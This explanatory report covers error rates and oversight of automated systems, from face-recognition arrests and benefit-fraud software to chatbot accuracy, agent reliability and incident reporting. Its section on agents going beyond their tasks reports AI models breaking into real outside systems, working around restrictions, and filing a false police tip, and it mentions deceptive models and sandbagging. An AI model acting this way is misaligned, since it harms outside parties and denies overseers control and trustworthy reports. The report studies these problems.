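Detroit police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. The contractor picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

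The line-up wasn't independent evidence. A search of millions of photographs can easily turn up innocent people who resemble the culprit, and anyone comparing those faces with the video is likely to make the same mistake as the software. A phone record placing Williams near the shop, for example, would have been independent evidence.

Williams sued in 2021. In June 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people or put them in a line-up based solely on face recognition. The city also agreed to review the cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

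Other cases have followed. In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police wanted her for bank fraud in North Dakota, where she says she had never been. She spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home. She is suing for $10 million, accusing the police of treating the facial recognition match as enough to arrest her, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

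In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar case proceed against a detective in Florence. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The complaint says the department's policy already allowed officers to use face recognition matches only as leads, so if that is true, a sensible rule didn't prevent the arrest.

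The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over a dozen. Nobody can turn these counts into an error rate because there is no national record of how many searches police make. The counts may also miss people who pleaded guilty or never learned why police suspected them.

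### The Rite Aid order

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more common in shops serving mostly Black and Asian communities. Staff followed customers, told them to leave, called the police or searched them, including a girl aged 11.

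According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, let staff add blurry photographs to the watchlist, and didn't track how often alerts were wrong. The company should have been suspicious when, in one five-day period, the system produced over 900 alerts by matching customers in more than 130 shops, from New York to Los Angeles, with a single photograph.

In December 2023 the FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. The order requires the company to delete the photographs used in its face recognition system and any algorithms built from them. If Rite Aid uses a similar system later, it must test it before deployment and regularly afterwards, and stop using it if it cannot control the risks. The order sets no maximum false match rate and binds only Rite Aid, but other retailers can read it as a list of precautions the FTC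 expects.

### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software to detect benefit fraud. It compared what claimants reported with their employers' records. When the figures differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and could then decide by itself that the claimant had committed fraud.

The software sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, which caused some of its mistakes. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The software would calculate that she had earned $500 every week, including the weeks she was unemployed.

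Another reason was that it could automatically find that people had committed fraud if they didn't reply to a questionnaire within about ten days. The questionnaires often went to online accounts that people had stopped checking. The penalty was four times the disputed amount on top of repayment, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

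After lawsuits and complaints, the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and had staff review old ones. Staff first checked 22,427 findings and reversed 20,965, or 93%. That rate covers only the accusations in that group, not all claimants MiDAS handled. Some people whose findings were reversed had still been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

The completed review, published in 2017, covered 40,195 automatic findings and reversed about 85% of them. Michigan refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action by people whose money it had seized.

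### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale with its Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019 the government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the earnings they had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing afterwards appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If that person had correctly reported no earnings while unemployed, the calculation produced a debt. The government then expected people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

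Robodebt was simple automation with no machine learning, and MiDAS relied mainly on fixed rules. Both calculated accurately from a false assumption, so testing their arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. It had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, which it agreed to refund. It paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2020 settlement, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million.

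### How well people catch the mistakes

The usual defence of such systems is that a person makes the final decision. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that there was "human involvement in every step of the process". Human involvement helps only if people notice when the software is wrong and are willing to overrule it.

Fussey and Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live face recognition and published the results in 2019. Operators rejected 16 of the 42 alerts, probably catching about half of the software's mistakes. Officers lost four of the remaining people in the crowd and stopped 22, but 14 of those were the wrong person. Today's software is much more accurate, but that may make operators more inclined to trust it.

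Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult. Policing Insight cites two standard tests in which people had error rates of up to 32.5% and 34%. In a study published in 2015, White and colleagues gave passport officers a photograph and eight similar faces that software had picked out, as in a police search. The officers were wrong about half the time, and untrained students were wrong equally often. Specialist examiners' error rate was about 20 percentage points lower, so training and selection can help.

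In benefits work, reviewers may hardly ever disagree with the software. Poland used a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures collected by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The clerks had little time and had to justify each change, which gave them good reasons to accept the system's answer, though the low rate could also mean that the system was nearly always right.

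Michigan allows a more direct comparison of fraud findings made with and without staff involvement. Besides the automatic findings, its agency reviewed 22,589 in which staff had played some part, and about 44% of these were wrong. That was roughly half the error rate of the automatic findings, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and 44% is still unacceptably high.

People are better at catching software's errors when they have information the software lacks. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. They reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. The staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, whereas an officer comparing two blurry photographs has only the images.

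The EU AI Act will require at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote face match before anyone acts on it, though governments can exempt the police. This may not help much if both people look at the same photograph, because the same lookalikes can fool both. Detroit now requires separate evidence, which addresses this problem.

### Good measurements, weak limits

Face recognition has better public tests than most kinds of AI. International standards define the error rates, NIST compares hundreds of products on the same photographs, and the National Physical Laboratory publishes results for different demographic groups. But in Britain and the United States no regulator has to approve a product before police use it, whereas the FDA has to approve many medical devices. The EU will treat such systems as high-risk, but the duties that come with that classification have not yet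 taken effect.

On 4 November 2026 the British government promised to go further, with a specific law, an independent watchdog and a binding code of practice, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police technology would need independent tests for bias, and the watchdog could seek a court order to stop a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) describes these as high-level proposals, so it is too early to know whether the code will set a maximum error rate. The government also says new software for the police database, available from 2027, is "without bias", though in December 2025 it claimed only that the software had no statistically significant bias.

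Little is also known in the US or Britain about what happens to people after a false match. Waymo must report its crashes to the US road safety regulator, and Sweden's breast screening trial counted cancers that appeared after a clear result. American police have no comparable national duty to report false matches. By November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

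Benefits software has no shared test like NIST's. The acceptable error rate depends on what an agency does after the software flags a claim. If one flag in three is correct, a flag may justify asking for a payslip, but it cannot justify a fine. An agency could measure the error rate cheaply before launch by having caseworkers investigate a random sample of flagged claims without telling them what the software had concluded. If Michigan had done this with MiDAS's first 100 fraud findings, it would probably have found about 85 mistakes before demanding any money.

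## What can be required of chatbots and agents that have no single task?

Michigan's fraud software made one kind of decision, so caseworkers could check its findings and work out how often it was wrong. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude may explain a tax rule, draft a letter and answer a question about chest pain. AI agents can also act, for example by operating a web browser or running code. These systems have no single error rate, because an error rate measures how often a system gets a particular task wrong.

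### Why the usual method breaks down

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most standards for managing AI risks predate general-purpose systems and assume a system with a narrow purpose. Under these standards, risk management starts with what the system is for. The developer of a system that reads medical scans can state this in a sentence. A chatbot's developer could say "answering questions", but a tester couldn't use that to decide which questions to ask or how many wrong answers to allow. The EU AI Act's accuracy rule for high-risk systems has the same limitation, because it ties "appropriate" accuracy to the system's intended purpose.

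The developer also has to consider uses it never intended. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Such a list is hard to complete because what a model can do depends on how someone words a request and which tools they connect to it.

One solution is to consider each use of the system separately. NIST's risk framework allows for "use-case profiles", which give guidance for one sector, such as health care or finance. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website to answer mortgage questions has given it an intended use, so someone can write test questions and set a pass mark. But many people use the developer's own app, where nobody has decided in advance what they will ask.

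Even a simple factual question may have no single right answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* explains that several chatbots gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. An answer can be right in Cardiff and wrong in Glasgow, and if the question didn't mention a place, a tester has to decide how to score it. Answers also go out of date. The chatbots sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current, so a developer cannot test an answer once and rely on it for a year.

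### Elections: four tests, very different error rates

Several organisations tested chatbots on American elections before the midterms of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, tested seven products on 63 close races, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or misstated a fact, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

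The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). Researchers first wrote a full answer to each question from official sources, and analysts then compared the models' answers with it. A correct answer still counted as incomplete if it left out something that could, for example, get a voter turned away at the polling station.

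The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county and checked more than 3,000 of the guides. It found that 48% did not say which congressional district the address was in, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Forum AI, which audits how chatbots handle news, judged bias and the choice of sources as well as factual accuracy. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 90% of answers about the midterms had a material flaw, and Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% contained a factual error.

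| Test | What counted as a fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline | 5.9% |
| Gardner | Outdated, or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Named the wrong congressional district | About 11% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Outdated or inaccurate (English) | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate (English) | 29% |
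| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | Factual error, bias or a poor source | 90% |

Much of the range in error rates comes from differences in how studies define a fault, but the choice of questions also affects the results. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue chose states with recent changes to election rules, lawsuits or past controversies, so its results probably overstate the error rate for the whole country.

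The rankings are also less certain than they look, because the institute asked each model each question only once, which gives 150 English answers per model. GPT-5.5 gave a complete and accurate answer 89% of the time and Gemini 84%, but with so few answers, chance could explain the difference. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and the four weakest models, which scored between 61% and 66%.

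Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the seven-chatbot test, because part of it used an interface meant for software developers. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. The institute's test also used developer interfaces for five of its six models, so it has the same weakness. It tested the sixth, Meta's chatbot, through the consumer product, typing in every question by hand because Meta did not offer comparable access for automated testing. Independent checks would be cheaper and fairer if developers had to give testers automated access to the product the public uses.

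Chatbots did much worse in Spanish than in English. In the institute's test, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. In the seven-chatbot test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A developer that reported only its English results would hide this gap.

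After the Post contacted Amazon, the company paused the voter guides on its Alexa assistant. A developer can therefore withdraw a task that its chatbot does badly, even though the chatbot has no single task.

### News and health

In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers (EBU, 2025). Attribution was missing, misleading or incorrect in 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies. The EBU is an association of broadcasters, which have an interest in how chatbots treat their work, but crediting a claim to the wrong source does make it harder to check.

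A test in February 2026 produced much better figures. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 questions from BBC stories published the same day in six regional services. The best systems answered over 90% of them correctly when they could choose from a list of answers, but scored 11–13% lower when they had to write the answer themselves, as they do for most users. The averages also hid differences between regions, according to the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*.

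The most informative recent study on health measured what people did with chatbots' answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

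Given the full description, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Some users left out important symptoms, and others did not pick the right suggestion from several that the chatbot offered. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. But the 60-point gap came from the conversation rather than a lack of medical knowledge, so medical exam scores would not have revealed it.

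### What a hallucination rate counts

Developers often summarise a chatbot's reliability as a hallucination rate, which is the number of false or unsupported statements divided by the number of things checked. Those things may be single claims or whole answers. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's claims are false and each answer contains ten claims. If the errors are independent, about 40% of its answers contain at least one:

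1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Both 5% and 40% are correct hallucination rates for the same chatbot.

Testers must also decide what to compare the claims with. In a test of summaries, a claim usually counts as a hallucination if the original document doesn't support it. If a newspaper article gives the wrong election date and the chatbot repeats it, that counts as an error in a test of factual knowledge but not in this kind of summary test.

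Refusals also affect the rate. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compared two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI argues that such rankings reward guessing, because a guess sometimes earns a point and saying "I don't know" never does. A test could instead subtract three points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p would then gain p − 3(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is above 75%. Setting the penalty requires a judgment about how harmful a wrong answer is, like deciding how many false alarms are as bad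 as a missed tumour.

Refusing to answer has drawbacks too. In the Post's test, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode named the wrong district least often, but only because they usually named none. A guide without a district is of little use to someone trying to find out who is on the ballot, though it is safer than one with the wrong candidates.

Finally, rates depend on how hard the questions are and whether the model may search the web. SimpleQA uses questions that an earlier OpenAI model had got wrong, so neither figure in the table estimates how often models err in everyday use. A published rate is meaningful only if the developer also states the questions, the unit, how refusals were treated and what counted as an error. Texas obtained a promise of roughly this kind of disclosure from Pieces Technologies. No general law requires such disclosure from chatbot developers, although a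 company may still have to pay if a false answer causes harm.

### Why an agent's average success is not its reliability

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step works 99% of the time and the steps are independent, an agent completes 100 of them without an error only 37% of the time:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For the agent to succeed nine times in ten, each step would have to work about 99.9% of the time. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which they rarely are. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, which makes success more likely than the calculation suggests, or it may build on the mistake for the next 50 steps.

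METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported in November that horizons on its mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

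This is very fast progress, but few employers would let someone who fails half the time work unsupervised. A simple model estimates how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed more often. If the chance of failure is the same in every minute of a task, an agent with horizon T, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks of length T, completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/T).

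| Success rate needed | Longest task for an agent with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes |

These are rough estimates rather than measurements. In METR's original paper of March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, where the model above would have predicted 19 minutes. By the zero-failure rule, measuring a 99% horizon directly would require about 300 suitable tasks without a failure. Users may not need 99% if failures are easy to correct. A programmer can test the agent's code and ask it to try again, but a company cannot take back a mistaken payment so easily.

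Agents with the same average success rate can also fail in very different ways. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of attempts at 100 tasks. Agent A always completes the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If each agent attempts every task eight times, A succeeds all eight times on 80 tasks, while B does so on only about 17 (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). A deployer can find out which tasks A cannot do and give them to people, but this doesn't work for B because it may fail any task on any attempt.

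Testers can tell the two apart only by repeating each task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did so in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the Princeton study of 14 models. They tested whether repeated runs gave the same result, whether rewording an instruction changed it, whether an agent's stated confidence predicted its success, and how harmful its failures were. They found that reliability had improved only slightly while the models' capabilities had grown quickly. The study dates from February, so it does not cover models released since. But its method would suit a legal requirement, because a regulator could ask for repeated runs without deciding what every agent is for.

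### Agents that went beyond their tasks

An agent can also do harm while succeeding at its task. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In September, Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

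Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and so did Google, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

In October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During evaluations and the company's own work, Claude had acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

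In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody. Detecting and reporting the incident took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic was using its own model and could study what the model had done. A small business that uses an agent to fill in forms would be less likely to notice such an incident, and a legal duty to report incidents quickly helps only once somebody has noticed one.

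A test that measures only whether an agent finishes its task could count some of these runs as successes, since getting around a restriction can help the agent finish. Testers would have to score forbidden actions separately, and a single serious one may matter more than hundreds of completed tasks.

Developers and deployers can also limit what an agent can do, as aircraft designers limit what one faulty component can do. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A customer whose agent needs the internet could let it fill in a form but require a person to submit it. But a person who has to approve hundreds of harmless forms a day may stop reading them.

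The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are getting technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Capability thresholds for severe risks

For the most severe risks, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, developers mostly set capability thresholds rather than maximum failure rates. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity, for example, applies to a model that could carry out an entire cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself.

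Making a model more reliable helps it stay under a limit on errors but brings it closer to a capability threshold, because the threshold concerns what the model can do when it works. Poorly chosen test questions can make a chatbot look more or less accurate than it is, but testers who don't know how to get the best from a model will make it look less dangerous than it is. A model could also deliberately underperform in tests to hide an ability, which is known as sandbagging.

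*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity and added safeguards. The model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy set no cybersecurity threshold. Anthropic had listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk in an earlier version of the policy but put off setting a threshold, and it left the category out of the February 2026 version. Anthropic did take precautions, and it now offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that apply for access, but outsiders could not have predicted those precautions from the policy.

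Where thresholds exist, their wording can be too vague to apply. One of Anthropic's biological thresholds covers models that "significantly help" skilled teams make weapons far deadlier than past ones. The company said in April that many existing models already met a literal reading of that description. It considered that reading different from the risk it had in mind and said it would probably revise the text.

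### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum for every company, measured the same way, and any company could exceed it. For cybersecurity, a model would need stronger safeguards if it completed the simulated network attack even once within a fixed computing budget. An auditor could check this, and both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have needed the stronger safeguards.

A test with only ten attempts could easily miss an ability that a model has. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed all ten, but a model that succeeds 10% of the time would also fail all ten in about 35% of such tests (0.9¹⁰). With 50 attempts, the chance of failing every one would fall to about 0.5%.

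The proposal also estimates how much harm a model would add under different release conditions:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

For the most advanced models, available to anyone through a public interface, the calculation gives about $68 billion of additional cybercrime damage a year. The paper compares this with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53. But SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, whereas most of the $68 billion comes from many small crimes such as phishing. The estimate also doesn't subtract the damage that AI prevents by helping defenders. The researchers assumed many of the inputs themselves and present the calculation as an illustration. It is more useful for showing which numbers are missing than for deciding whether to release a model.

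For biological risks, the researchers found too little evidence to propose a number. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model can supply information, but much of the difficulty is in practical laboratory work. For AI that speeds up AI research, they would watch for a break in the trend of AI progress. This avoids guessing at particular harms, but it can detect an acceleration only after it has begun.

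Developers' current policies leave much more to their own judgment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible criteria don't fully explain the low scores. But the scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

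These policies now have some legal force. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show they comply with the EU AI Act by following a code of practice that requires such a policy. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaching its own published policy, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A developer that makes precise promises therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that makes vague ones.

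### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

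The decision is good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a commercially important product. It concerned the same kind of behaviour as the agent incidents, and a test of knowledge or task success could have missed that behaviour. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A delay of about a month is a small sacrifice for a safer model, but a company could find a longer delay much harder to accept while its competitors keep releasing models. No American regulator had set the standard or had to approve either decision, so the public's protection depended on OpenAI's willingness to apply its own rules.

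### METR's check on Anthropic

An outside evaluator can test whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence. In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developer's intentions.

METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not have reached that conclusion from the published report alone, which is a strong argument for giving evaluators access to confidential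 material.

That access currently depends on the companies. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. This is considerable independence for a voluntary arrangement, but METR still needs Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic also gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

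METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. That reason gets weaker with each new model. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, and safety would then have to depend on working safeguards rather than on models being unable to complete dangerous tasks.

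## How are unsafe outcomes found once a system is in use?

Some faults are so rare that testing before release will probably miss them. If a fault affects 1 patient in 10,000, a test on 2,000 patients has only an 18% chance of including anyone it affects. If hospitals then use the system on 500,000 patients a year, the fault will affect about 50 of them.

Other faults arise only after a system is in use. A hospital may start using software on patients it was not designed for, such as children. An update can also introduce a fault, like the one that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses.

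People also change how they work with a system. Suppose an AI system drafts the letters a hospital gives to patients going home, and 10% of its drafts name a wrong medicine or dose. At first, doctors correct 80% of these mistakes, so 2% of the signed letters are wrong. After months of mostly good drafts, the doctors read less carefully and correct only 60%. The share of wrong letters doubles to 4%, though the software is as accurate as before.

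### Checking a sample of outputs

The hospital can detect this rise by checking a random sample of signed letters and keeping a running total:

1. A pharmacist defines what counts as an error and measures the normal rate, here 2%.
2. Each week, a computer picks letters at random, including ones that nobody has complained about.
3. The pharmacist compares each letter with the patient's prescriptions.
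4. The pharmacist adds 1 point to the total for each wrong letter and subtracts 0.03 for each correct one, but never lets the total fall below zero.
5. If the total reaches 7, the hospital looks for the cause.

At an error rate of 2%, 100 letters add 2 points on average and subtract 2.94, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 4%, they add 4 and subtract 2.88, so the total climbs. Statisticians call this method a cumulative sum chart, and E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory goods.

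A simpler method is a control chart, which treats each month separately. If the pharmacist checks 100 letters a month, the expected number of errors is 2, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 1.4. The usual alarm limit is three standard deviations above the expected number, or 6.2, so 7 errors in a month would trigger an investigation. The hospital could also check one large sample.

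| Method | Alarm | Checks needed to notice a rise to 4% | False alarms while the rate is still 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample of 600 | 19 or more errors | 600, with an 88% chance of noticing | In about 4% of samples |
| Control chart, 100 a month | 7 or more errors in a month | About 940 on average | About one in 24,500 checks |
| Running total | 7 points | About 520 on average | About one in 26,000 checks |

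The running total can reveal a problem sooner than the control chart because it includes results from earlier months. Five errors in each of three successive months would not trigger the control chart, but they would bring the running total close to its limit.

Even the fastest method lets many errors through. At 25 checks a week, the 520 checks take about five months. If the hospital sends 500 letters a week, about 210 more patients than usual would get a wrong letter in that time. Checking 100 letters a week would cut that number to about 50.

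An average can also hide a local problem. If the error rate rises from 2% to 12% on a ward that sends a tenth of the letters, the rate for the whole hospital rises only to 3%. Keeping a separate total for each ward would reveal the problem sooner but would require more checks.

Missed diagnoses are much harder to monitor. If 2% of chest scans contain a tumour, a hospital needs about 26,000 scans to get 520 that contain one, and it may learn of a missed tumour only years later. For rare and serious harms, regulators therefore rely mainly on reports of individual events.

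### Monitoring and reporting in the EU

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, which should rule out simply waiting for complaints. But the article doesn't specify how many outputs to check or how large a change should prompt action. The Commission was due to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy replaces the template with guidance, due by 2 September 2027.

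Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. The developer must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. For medical devices, the reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU medical device law has its own rules for reporting injuries. In practice, both articles will matter only once the postponed duties for high-risk systems begin.

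The EU's code of practice already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report a death within 10 days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to METR's comparison of AI safety laws. The reports go to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026.

### Reporting in the United States

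American carmakers and robotaxi companies report crashes under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers both driverless systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person remains responsible. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

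A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the system caused it. The company must report even an unverified allegation. These rules produce some irrelevant reports, but they prevent a company from withholding a report because it considers its software blameless. The order does not cover dangerous driving without an impact, so a company does not have to report a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody.

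Since 1984, the FDA has required medical device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models. They require reports of "critical safety incidents", which New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines as any of the following:

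- harm from a catastrophic risk in SB 53's sense, such as an autonomous cyberattack that does over $1 billion in damage
- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after the developer loses control of it
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Starting in January 2027, Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours.

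| Rule | Must be reported | Deadline | Recipient | What the public can see | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority | Article 73 requires no publication | December 2027 or August 2028 |
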